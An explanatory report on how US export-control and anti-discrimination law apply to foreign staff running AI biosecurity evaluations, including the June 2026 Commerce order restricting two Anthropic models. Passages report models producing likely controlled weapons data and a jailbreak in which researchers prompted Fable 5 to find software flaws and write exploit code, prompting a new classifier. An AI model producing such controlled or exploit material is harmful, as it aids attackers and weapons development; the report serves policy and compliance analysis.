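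These exclusions apply to information, whatever document it appears in. A confidential question can therefore consist entirely of published information, and an unpublished answer to a public question may include information that has not been published. *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies*, a lawyer's article on JD Supra, similarly says that training datasets can be technical data because of their content, regardless of file type.

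| Material | Likely position |
|---|---|
| WMDP question and answer key | Published under the EAR, and probably public domain under the ITAR |
| Private question taken entirely from a published paper | The information is published, even though the question isn't |
| Private reference answer that includes an expert's own method | Not published, so possibly controlled |
| A model's choice of A, B, C or D | No technical information beyond the public question |
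| A model's written explanation | Depends on whether its content is already public |
| A grader's correction based on laboratory experience | Not published, so possibly controlled |

WMDP's format has a legal advantage because the model doesn't write any explanation. The test software only checks to which of the four answer letters the model assigns the highest probability. All five members of the San Francisco team could therefore write the code, run the test and study every result.

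### When a model combines public facts

A written answer is harder to classify, because a model can combine public facts in a way that nobody has published. The Law Reform Institute tested whether current models already produce controlled information. Two of the three people who wrote Bloomfield and colleagues' article work at the institute.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes the test. The institute worked with an ITAR specialist who had analyzed for DDTC whether items belonged on the Munitions List. It put questions about several of the list's categories to models from four leading US developers. The questions were straightforward, and the testers did not try to get around the models' safeguards. Every model produced information that would likely count as ITAR technical data in at least one category. The institute hasn't named the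 categories, to avoid helping people evade the controls.

The institute calls the result a proof of concept, not a full measurement of what the models can do. Nobody built anything to check that the answers were correct, and a design that doesn't work may not be technical data. The article also doesn't explain how the testers ruled out answers that were in the public domain, and the specialist's opinion isn't a DDTC ruling. The test gives companies good reason to check their models' answers, but it doesn't show how often a typical evaluation would produce controlled information, or whether the categories included biology.

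The first argument for treating such answers as controlled is that the definitions of technology and technical data cover a model's text as much as a person's. Just Security adds that a model can combine scattered sources into something that appears in none of them. Some of a model's training data may count as published under the EAR without meeting the ITAR's stricter test. Also, only the person who asks a public chatbot a question receives its answer, so the company hasn't published it.

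The last argument is weaker than it seems, because information that an answer repeats from a library book is public no matter how few people read the answer. The argument about combining sources is more serious. The government won a court order with a similar argument in the *Progressive* case, although that case concerned nuclear secrets, not export controls.

An opponent of controlling these answers could reply that the model has only arranged public facts, as a reader in a library might. If that arrangement is controlled, an unpublished review article could be controlled too, even if every sentence in it has a public source. The ITAR's exclusion for commonly taught scientific principles supports this reply, because much of a model's reasoning applies those principles. The EAR's "required" test also supports it. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that international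 standards contain the same test and generally exempt basic scientific research. It finds that many governments are unsure how those standards apply to AI, although its analysis covers algorithms, training data and models, not models' answers.

This reply is convincing when the model's answer summarizes what several papers already explain, but much less so when the model supplies a missing step or correctly chooses between conflicting published methods. The exclusion for general principles doesn't help much in those cases either. A university course may teach the chemistry behind a process, but the exclusion doesn't obviously cover detailed instructions for applying that chemistry to a particular military item.

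A company could also raise the First Amendment in court. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that it likely protects text generated with a language model as a tool. They also regard limits on access to models through an API (the connection other software uses) as a prior restraint, a government restriction on speech before it happens. Those limits would affect the public, whereas a deemed export license concerns one employee's access to certain information. A company would take a large risk by planning an evaluation around winning in court.

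Until the agencies issue guidance, the cautious approach is to treat a detailed answer about a listed item as possibly controlled unless a reviewer can find the whole answer, not just the separate facts, in public sources. Just Security estimates that an expert typically needs hours to classify information. If a test produced 500 written answers and each took three hours to check, one reviewer working 40 hours a week would need more than 37 weeks. A company with only a few weeks for testing would have to keep most of the answers from some of its foreign staff or ask for fewer written answers.

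### What an international team can measure

With public material alone, the whole team can measure what a model knows, compare models, check whether a new version knows more than the last one, and see whether unlearning has worked. To deal with memorized answers, they can follow a suggestion from Li and colleagues and write questions from papers published after the model's training data ends. Those papers are public, but the model wasn't trained on them. The team will need to replace these questions over time, because the next model may be trained on the same papers.

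The team can test some practical skills too. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* also uses a 200-question test of molecular biology troubleshooting made by the biosecurity group SecureBio. The biological controls mostly don't cover questions about ordinary laboratory methods and unlisted organisms, even if the questions are unpublished.

A test built from public material can't show whether a model could turn its knowledge into a workable plan for a listed agent. To find that out, evaluators would need to read long written answers, especially the parts that go beyond the published literature. Such a test also can't measure a model's tacit knowledge, because graders need unpublished knowledge to judge the answers. The team might learn that a model has extensive knowledge of virology, but not whether it could help an amateur fix a failed experiment with a dangerous virus.

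A company could use a public test to decide which models need closer study. Li and colleagues suggest that models above a certain WMDP score could get a fuller evaluation, in which biosecurity experts try to draw out dangerous answers. The whole team could run the public test, and only people with the necessary authorization would read the answers in the fuller one. For most listed pathogens, the Commerce rules would still let the Canadian, British and Indian members take part without a license. But even GPT-4 did so well in biology that almost any cautious threshold would now send every leading model to the restricted stage.

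## Limiting a team to US persons: the General Motors settlement

The simplest way to avoid needing deemed export licenses for a restricted evaluation is to let only US persons work on it. In the San Francisco team of five, this rule would leave only the Chinese citizen with a green card. The Canadian, British and Indian members would have to leave, even though they can lawfully read most transcripts about listed pathogens. If the managers insisted on US citizens, nobody would be left, and the company might also break discrimination law. The Justice Department has pursued General Motors and SpaceX over restrictions of this kind.

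### What General Motors asked of its new staff

General Motors used a process it called "citizenship verification" to check whether staff could see export-controlled information. As part of it, the company required green-card holders to show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start work. According to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* with the company, this practice lasted from at least July 2019 until at least September 2021.

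The passport was irrelevant, because a green card is enough to prove that someone is a US person. A green card holder whose passport had expired could therefore lose a job for lacking a document that export law didn't require, while US citizens didn't have to show a passport at all.

General Motors also combined the export check with Form I-9, which American employers use to confirm that a new hire is allowed to work. For that form, workers can choose documents from official lists, and many of the documents don't reveal citizenship. Until May 2021, staff at headquarters and at least one field office asked noncitizens for specific documents or for more than the law required.

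General Motors settled in April 2023, nearly three years after the investigation began. It paid $365,000 and denied breaking the law. For two years it had to keep the two checks separate, with a different contact person for each and separate storage even for copies of the same document. It also had to train its staff, explain the legal basis whenever an export form asked about citizenship, and send the department its I-9 data every six months.

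An AI company can avoid the same mistake by first asking whether someone is a US person. If the person says yes and provides proof, the company asks nothing further. Only a foreign person needs to list the citizenships and residencies that BIS and DDTC use to decide which country an export goes to. The department advises employers to make this check only for jobs that involve controlled items, so a company has no reason to ask its accountants.

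### The discrimination law

The relevant provision is section 1324b of title 8 of the U.S. Code's *Unfair immigration-related employment practices*. It covers hiring, recruitment for a fee, and firing, and it prohibits two kinds of discrimination:

- National origin discrimination is unlawful against anyone with permission to work, including people on visas. For larger employers, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers this instead.
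- Citizenship discrimination is unlawful only against a "protected individual". The term covers US citizens and nationals, most permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, but not people on temporary work visas.

The export rules take their category of "protected individual" from this section, so the people whom an employer can't reject over citizenship are nearly the same people who can read controlled files without a license. But permanent residents generally lose their protection from citizenship discrimination if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, even though they remain US persons under the export rules. The green-card holder on the team of five could therefore have full legal access to the files but no claim for citizenship discrimination. The ban on national origin discrimination would still apply.

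The statute does not clearly prohibit rejecting a Canadian applicant because she has only a work visa. But the Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024), a fact sheet first published with the General Motors settlement, tells employers not to use export rules as a reason to limit jobs by immigration status. JD Supra's *Anti-Discrimination Concerns in Light of U.S. Export Control Compliance Requirements* says the department is concerned about hiring policies that admit only US persons. Another law firm's article on JD Supra adds that the department expects employers to allow reasonable time for an export license.

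The department's advice is stricter than the text of the statute here, but a company would be wise to follow it. A policy that turned away Chinese visa holders but accepted British ones could also lead to a claim of national origin discrimination.

Section 1324b covers refusing to hire someone, but not ordinary work assignments, such as keeping an employee away from a particular file. The Civil Rights Act does cover those assignments if the reason is national origin. A company can therefore hire the Canadian but withhold a transcript that she needs a license to read.

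### The case against SpaceX

In August 2023, the Justice Department filed a complaint alleging that SpaceX discriminated against refugees and people granted asylum between September 2018 and May 2022. SpaceX had said in job postings and public statements that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and green-card holders. The department replied that export law does not restrict hiring this way, and that refugees and people granted asylum can see controlled information on the same terms as citizens. The complaint also covered jobs for cooks, baristas and dishwashers.

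The Justice Department counted one person with asylum and no refugees among about 10,000 people SpaceX hired from 2018 to 2022, according to NPR's *The Justice Department is suing SpaceX for allegedly not hiring refugees* (2023). That count is hard to interpret without knowing how many people from these groups applied. The individual rejections are stronger evidence. One rejected applicant had a degree from Georgia Tech and nine years of engineering experience.

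SpaceX denied the allegations and said it had hired hundreds of noncitizens. It also sued in federal court in Texas, arguing that the Justice Department's in-house tribunal was unconstitutional. The federal judge thought SpaceX would probably win its challenge to how the tribunal's judges were appointed, and halted the department's case in November 2023, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp v. Bell*.

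The department dropped the case in February 2025, a month after the change of administration. The tribunal's *Order Confirming Dismissal* (OCAHO, 2025) shows that it did so "with prejudice", meaning it can't bring the same claims again. No judge decided whether SpaceX had discriminated. General Motors had also settled without a ruling, so neither case is a binding precedent for an AI company. But the department's position is sound on the main legal point, because the export regulations treat refugees and people with asylum as US persons.

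### When a company may require citizenship

An employer may limit a job to citizens if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, or if the Attorney General determines that the limit is essential for doing business with a government agency. Some weapons-risk jobs meet this test, such as those that require a clearance for nuclear weapon data or fall under a contract like the Air Force's in the Roth case.

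An employer may also prefer a US citizen over an equally qualified noncitizen. That applies to a choice between two finalists, but it doesn't justify a job advertisement that excludes green-card holders.

The table applies these rules to some made-up wording for a job on a biology evaluation.

| Wording in the advertisement | Likely position |
|---|---|
| "US citizens only, because of export controls" | Unlawful, since export law has no such requirement |
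| "Citizens and green-card holders only, under the ITAR" | Unlawful, since it excludes refugees and people with asylum |
| "US persons only", with all the groups listed | Not clearly unlawful, but against the department's advice |
| "We may need government authorization to share some information with staff who are not US persons" | Consistent with the department's advice |
| "Must be able to obtain a clearance, as our government contract requires" | Lawful if the contract does require it |

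### Enforcement in 2026

The Justice Department now concentrates on employers that favor foreign workers over Americans. It relaunched its Protecting U.S. Workers Initiative in 2025, and its first settlement was with Epik Solutions, a technology recruiter that had preferred people on H-1B visas. The eighth settlement involved job advertisements written with an AI tool. Some of the advertisements accepted only applicants with certain visas.

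The thirteenth settlement was with OpenAI, in August 2026. According to the Justice Department's *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers*, OpenAI left jobs off its careers website, made applicants mail paper forms, and advertised on the radio late at night. The company had to advertise these jobs before it could sponsor foreign employees for green cards. It agreed to pay $3.2 million over fewer than ten positions but denied the allegations, HR Dive reported.

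Investigators might therefore give less priority to a company that illegally turns away a refugee today than they would have in 2023. But section 1324b still applies, and a rejected applicant can file a charge within 180 days. If the department doesn't take up a charge of deliberate discrimination, the applicant can take the case to an administrative judge.

A cautious employer may be tempted to exclude too many people because the fines for discrimination are smaller than those for export violations. For a first order, the statute sets a fine of $250 to $2,000 per person discriminated against, before adjustments for inflation, while an ITAR violation can cost over $1.2 million. But an employer that discriminates may also owe back pay, so comparing the fines alone is misleading. OpenAI's settlement came to more than $320,000 per position.

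### A technology control plan

Instead of limiting a team to US persons, a company can control what its foreign staff see. The usual method is a technology control plan, which BIS asks for with a license application. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, Just Security, July 2026) lists the elements BIS looks for: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

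For a biology evaluation, the plan would put transcripts, reference answers and graders' comments in a separate encrypted store. Only authorized readers would hold the keys. Managers would grant access to named individuals for a specific project, and that access would end when the project ends.

At other companies, a log of who opened which file is usually enough, but an employee at an AI company with access to an unreleased model can use it to generate controlled information that was never in a file. Khawam and Schnabel therefore want AI companies to also log what staff type into internal models and the models' outputs. These logs may themselves contain controlled information, so the company has to restrict who reviews them.

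Before the test, staff would need a briefing on how to handle an unexpected answer and whom to tell. A regular audit would compare the access list with current immigration records and check a sample of the logs.

A control plan doesn't authorize any release, so the company still breaks the rules if it has no license and a controlled transcript reaches the Chinese evaluator on a work visa. The plan can make such a release less likely and give the company accurate records to disclose afterward.

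### Dividing an evaluation

Much of the work on an evaluation doesn't require anyone to read the model's answers. The company could divide the work like this:

1. Engineers of any nationality build the test harness, the software that sends questions to the model, stores its answers and calculates scores. They try it out with harmless questions on a model that is already public.
2. Foreign biologists write questions and grading guides from their own expertise. The company then restricts who else can read the material.
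3. A US person loads the sensitive questions and runs the test on the unreleased model.
4. Authorized graders read the answers, enter a score for each, and write any comments in a restricted field.
5. The harness sends the scores, refusal counts and running times to a dashboard that everyone can open.

The dashboard should accept only numbers and preset labels. Error messages are a likely leak because software often prints the text that caused a failure. If the harness crashes on a real answer, an authorized engineer has to reproduce the fault with harmless text before asking a foreign colleague to fix it.

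This arrangement suits engineers better than biologists. A Canadian virologist can write an excellent grading guide, but it will cover only the answers she expects. If the model suggests something new, a less expert grader has to judge it without her. The grader could ask her about the published literature, but that would help much less than showing her the answer.

The company can reduce the loss by restricting only what it has to. The Canadian, British and Indian members should not see unsorted transcripts, mainly because some might contain military technical data or concern one of the two toxins under the strictest Commerce controls. A US person could do a quick first sort, releasing refusals and textbook answers to everyone and answers about natural pathogens to those three. At ten minutes each, 500 transcripts would take one reader about 83 hours, or two weeks, which is slow for a four-week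 test but far quicker than classifying every answer in full. The reader would have to know enough biology to recognize an altered agent, and should hold back any transcript they are unsure about.

### The case for vetting

Khawam and Schnabel think companies should also decide access partly by checking the individuals. They wrote soon after the June 2026 order that shut Anthropic's foreign staff out of two models, and they wanted an alternative to blanket bans. Their proposal scales the check to the harm a person's access could cause:

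| Access | Check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and government watchlists |
| Querying unreleased models, or running weapons-risk evaluations | Also travel, contacts and business or financial ties involving certain countries |
| Moving model weights, or disabling safeguards | A more rigorous review, modeled for the most sensitive roles on the government's guidelines for security clearances, with continuous monitoring |

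Part of their case rests on a precedent, section 126.18 of the ITAR, which allows some transfers to employees of other nationalities if their employer has screened them for "substantive contacts" with listed countries. It supports the principle that conduct can matter more than nationality, but the exemption is for foreign organizations that DDTC has already approved to receive the data. An American company can't use it for its own staff in San Francisco.

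Vetting therefore doesn't replace a license, as Khawam and Schnabel acknowledge. They expect companies to keep Chinese nationals out of some weapons-risk evaluations, because some answers might fall under the ITAR and its policy of denying licenses for China. Even a perfect vetting result would change little about this job for the Chinese evaluator on a work visa. It would do more for foreign staff who use unreleased models for other work, and whom a cautious company might otherwise exclude.

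California law is another obstacle. A company that hires an outside investigator to check an employee must disclose the nature of the inquiry, get written permission, and let the employee request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because employers shouldn't share a counterintelligence assessment with the candidate. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government do the sensitive part of the check and give the company only a recommendation. A presidential memorandum in June 2026 had already listed personnel vetting among the things agencies could help AI companies with. Khawam and Schnabel also propose that Congress override the state procedures for a narrow set of sensitive jobs.

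A secret recommendation would be hard on an employee who lost access because of an error, since they couldn't see the reasons or correct them. It would also leave the company open to claims of citizenship discrimination, because section 1324b excuses such discrimination when a law or government contract requires it, and a recommendation is not a law or a contract.

Checks on contacts can also fall mostly on people from particular countries, even if nationality isn't a criterion. The British-Iranian team member might visit parents in Tehran every year, which would count as both regular travel and continuing contact. The green-card holder might have family in Shanghai. The General Motors agreement barred export checks that placed unnecessary burdens on particular groups of US persons, so a company should give everyone in the same role the same review, including citizens born in the United States.

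Some academics fear that automated screening of researchers could repeat the China Initiative, according to Marine Corps Times. Under that program, the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and later dropped nearly all the charges. David Cattler, who used to run the agency that screens people for clearances, told the outlet that automated tools should support human analysts, who can assess context and intent.

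The Federation of American Scientists warns that a scientist refused a grant on security grounds still has the idea and may look for money abroad. A company that removes an evaluator faces a similar risk, because the evaluator can take their expertise to a foreign competitor. Khawam and Schnabel use much the same argument against blanket bans, but it also applies to their own proposal whenever a check wrongly excludes someone. A company that adopts their proposal should therefore let excluded people appeal and offer them other work in the meantime.

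## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

The order that prompted Khawam and Schnabel's vetting proposal did not provide for vetting. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign person could access two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, regardless of their nationality or what they used the models for. Commerce withdrew the order 18 days later.

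### From June 9 to July 1

Anthropic had released both models on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried in News Times, quotes the letter. Lutnick required a license for any export, reexport or transfer of either model, "including deemed export or deemed re-export", to any destination or to any foreign person "wherever located". He threatened civil and criminal penalties and set no end date.

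Anthropic couldn't reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. Its technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the following Monday, and talks continued for the next two weeks.

On June 26, Lutnick sent another letter, which Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes. Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to a list of more than 100 American companies and agencies and their foreign employees. Lutnick didn't mention Fable 5, the version of the same model with stronger safeguards. A Canadian engineer at Anthropic could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but Anthropic still needed a license to give that engineer Fable 5.

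That lasted four days, until Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, again by a letter from Lutnick (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). Fable 5 became available worldwide again on July 1. Mythos 5 returned more slowly because Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other American and foreign partners could have it.

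### What the government and Anthropic say happened

Much of the government's account comes from unnamed officials. One told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that Commerce acted after another company claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, or get around its safeguards. The official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official blamed the order on Anthropic's response to the government's concerns.

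Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the fullest public explanation at a House hearing in July. When asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm, he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI standards center.

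Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, said the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later said that researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities, and that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight other models it named, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration.

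Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. According to the company, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI's assessment would be useful evidence, since Kessler named the same office when he defended the order, but only Anthropic has described it publicly.

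Both sides agree that somebody got past a safeguard, but they disagree about whether that matters if other models can do the same thing. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do and controlling it simply because it has a sensitive capability. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is a strong defense if Commerce applied the first rationale, but nearly irrelevant if it applied the second. Commerce has not said which one it used.

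A jailbreak is also an odd reason for a restriction based on nationality, because an American can use one as easily as a Canadian. The order makes more sense if officials were worried about who already had the models. Semafor reported that the government was concerned about Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Hoefer mentions a separate, single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government never raised this with the company. Even if the report is right, it doesn't explain why Commerce included Anthropic's own foreign staff.

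### The legal grounds for the letter

The June 12 letter was an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS tells one company that it needs a license for specified exports. BIS often uses these letters for chips and chip-making equipment bound for China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the letters normally concern specific customers, stay confidential, and often come before a public rule. BIS can also issue them quickly. Kessler told the House committee that they don't need formal sign-off from the other departments that review license applications.

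Lutnick cited two provisions, according to the law firm analysis in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows BIS to require a license for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

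Neither fits easily. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to everyone who wasn't a US person. Commerce could argue that a model sent to a friendly country might still reach Chinese military intelligence, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern. But the firm knows of no precedent for using this section to require a license for every foreign person in the world. It is hard to see how a British biologist working in San Francisco creates the same risk as an unknown customer abroad.

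The other provision, section 4817, requires an interagency and public notice process before the government identifies an emerging technology. On June 18, four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had followed that process (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said none was necessary. His reported explanation concerned how BIS issues is-informed letters, which doesn't settle whether a letter that relies on section 4817 can skip the process that section requires.

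Not all legal opinion was against the government. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. The case for the order is strongest if a court gives officials wide latitude on national security, and weaker if the court has to decide what Anthropic would be exporting.

### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce treated the model itself as a controlled item and letting a person use it as an export. Both claims were new.

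The deemed export rule applies only when technology or source code is released. Fable 5 users type questions and receive answers without seeing the model's source code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. On that reading, a Canadian employee who learns about some code by asking Fable 5 to check it has received no controlled information about Fable.

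BIS had also taken this view of cloud services for years. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Companies have relied on them to conclude that remote use of software is not an export, provided that no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on the BIS website in late June 2026. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power to regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks that power now. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes write a power into law just to settle a dispute over whether it already exists.

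Commerce's best reply is probably distillation, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this to its models. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, access starts to look like a slow way of handing over the model. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with object code, which the EAR's deemed export rule excludes even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work backward from an executable program to its source code. The comparison seems right for ordinary use, since an evaluator who runs a few hundred prompts sends far too few to distill a frontier model.

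The essay also suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the exclusion for published software, since so many people could use Fable 5. That argument looks weak because customers never received a copy of the model that they could pass on.

Commerce could instead have targeted the models' answers, which may contain controlled information. But it would have had to identify which controlled items the answers concerned, and Lutnick's letter named only the models.

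### Model weights

Staff who handle the weights are in a different position. Anyone who has a model's weights and knows its architecture can run it without the company's permission, so giving a foreign engineer the weights transfers much more than giving them chat access. The Harvard essay accepts that access to weights is probably a release of technology.

In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a control number, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so Anthropic had no enforced list entry to check in June 2026. Mayer Brown notes that even the 2025 rule covered only weights and left open whether a model as a whole counts as technology.

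The "E" in 4E091 marks the entry as technology, but weights could also be seen as part of an executable program. If they are closer to object code, the ordinary deemed export rule might not cover them, even when an employee can copy them. BIS hasn't resolved this, so a company that gives foreign engineers access to weights can't be sure how the bureau would treat them.

### How the order differed from the ordinary rule

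Under the ordinary rule, the company considers what information a file contains and which country the reader is from. The June 12 order applied to foreign nationals regardless of their country or the information involved. A French employee needed a license even to have Fable 5 proofread a holiday request, although the answer would have contained nothing subject to export controls.

The table below shows how the order would have affected the San Francisco team of five if they had worked for Anthropic. The transcripts column gives the ordinary Commerce rule for production information on most listed pathogens.

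| Team member | Controlled pathogen transcript | Either model, June 12 to 26 | Mythos 5, after the June 26 letter | Fable 5, June 26 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen with a green card | No license | No license | No license | No license |
| Canadian citizen on a work visa | No license | License | No license | License |
| British citizen on a work visa, also Iranian | No license | License | No license | License |
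| Indian citizen on a work visa | No license | License | No license | License |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | License | License | No license | License |

For two weeks, the Canadian could lawfully read a controlled transcript about a listed pathogen but couldn't ask Mythos 5 even a harmless question. The ordinary rule still applied alongside the order. The June 26 letter gave the Chinese evaluator on a work visa access to Mythos 5 by removing the license requirement for the model. On the wording Semafor quotes, it didn't authorize the release of controlled pathogen information in one of the model's answers.

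The parts of the letter that reporters have quoted don't cover transcripts that already existed. A saved transcript isn't the model, so a foreign evaluator could presumably keep reading old ones if the ordinary rules allowed it. It is less clear whether an American colleague could type in new questions for the evaluator and pass back the answers. Commerce might have seen that as indirect access, so a company in this position would be wise to ask before trying it.

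Descriptions of the order also differed on who it covered. Anthropic's statement referred to "any foreign national", and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, wrote that the order covered the company's non-citizen employees. But Lutnick's letter used the EAR term "foreign person", which excludes green-card holders. A manager who relied on the news reports would have locked out the green-card holder on the team of five for no legal reason.

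### Foreign testers during the ban

There is no public account of what Anthropic's foreign safety and security testers did between June 12 and June 26. The company hasn't said how many there were, whether it moved them to other work, or whether it applied for licenses for any of them. It also hasn't said how it cut off their access, or whether its American employees kept theirs.

Anthropic says it examined Amazon's report, reproduced the results and trained a new classifier during the ban, so somebody must have been running Fable 5. Unless Commerce had granted licenses, only US persons could lawfully have run it. Foreign staff could still have run the comparison tests on the eight other models, which the order didn't cover. They could also have written prompts or worked on software that didn't require access to the two restricted models.

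The restriction on Fable 5 work lasted until June 30 because Lutnick's June 26 letter didn't mention that model. Any foreign specialist who had helped build its safeguards was therefore shut out the entire time Anthropic was repairing them. In the month before the launch, the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many were foreign persons, so it isn't possible to say how much the order slowed the repair.

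Individual licenses would probably have come too late to help. Lutnick's letter explained how to apply, but if Anthropic had applied for its foreign testers on June 15 and BIS had taken its 2025 average of 62 days, the answers would have arrived on August 16, nearly seven weeks after Commerce lifted the controls. Commerce may have been willing to move faster than usual.

The British government's AI Security Institute, which tested the models from outside the company, was in the middle of an evaluation when it lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The British government lobbied the White House for an exemption and was reportedly told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Semafor describes the organizations in the June 26 letter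 as American, so the institute was probably not among them. No public report says when it regained access to Mythos 5.

The institute's access has remained uncertain since the controls ended. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without first giving it to the British testers, although comparable American organizations did get it beforehand. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that Anthropic has not explained the decision. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release at around the same time, so there was no general ban on British testing.

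Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American AI companies to return to China. That is plausible, since an employee who has lost access to their work once has reason to worry about losing it again, but nobody has published figures showing that people left because of the order.

### What other laboratories were told

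OpenAI faced a different kind of restriction. On June 26, the day Anthropic got its partial exemption, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. It had shared the list of partners with the government. Ruwitch and Simon (2026), in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*, report that OpenAI agreed to let the administration screen the new model's users.

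This request limited who could use GPT-5.6 outside OpenAI. Nothing in the public reports suggests that it was an export order or that it kept OpenAI's foreign employees away from the model. OpenAI's foreign evaluators may therefore have kept working on an unreleased model while Anthropic's were barred from one that had been on general sale.

The four members of Congress asked Lutnick to say by June 26 whether Commerce had sent similar letters to other AI developers or intended to. No reply appears to be public. No other laboratory has announced that it received such a letter, but this is weak evidence that none did, because is-informed letters are confidential. Anthropic's became known only because the company had to explain why its models had disappeared. A laboratory that received a letter about an unreleased model might have nothing to explain to customers.

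Other companies have good reason to prepare for a similar order. Kessler told the House committee that AI companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they don't follow the voluntary process in the president's June 2 executive order. Under that process, developers can give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release. Mayer Brown thinks the Anthropic letter, read broadly, could require licenses for foreign employees who develop or maintain AI systems at any company. On a narrower reading, BIS was worried only about the two Anthropic models' ability to help hackers.

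The most useful preparation is an accurate list of which employees are US persons, kept separate from hiring decisions. With one, a company could take an hour or so to cut off only the people an order covers, and the rest of its safety team could keep working. Anthropic's problem on June 12 was mainly with its customers, whose nationality it didn't know. It has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

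### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The only known lawsuit over the order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers. It sued in federal court in Washington on June 23. Legion built its product on Anthropic's models, and its development team includes Canadians who work from Canada. It called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to set the order aside. Anthropic is not a party to the case.

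Legion argues that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports. It also argues that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which a separate law on economic emergencies protects from certain controls. The Export Control Reform Act argument is stronger than the informational materials argument, because Lutnick relied on that act, which doesn't contain the same protection.

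Even if Legion had won, the ruling might not have settled the position of foreign staff in the United States. Legion's developers were in Canada, so the court would have had to decide whether using a model remotely from abroad is an export. It could have done that without deciding when an employee in San Francisco receives a deemed export. A broad ruling that using a model releases no technology would have helped both Legion's developers and foreign staff.

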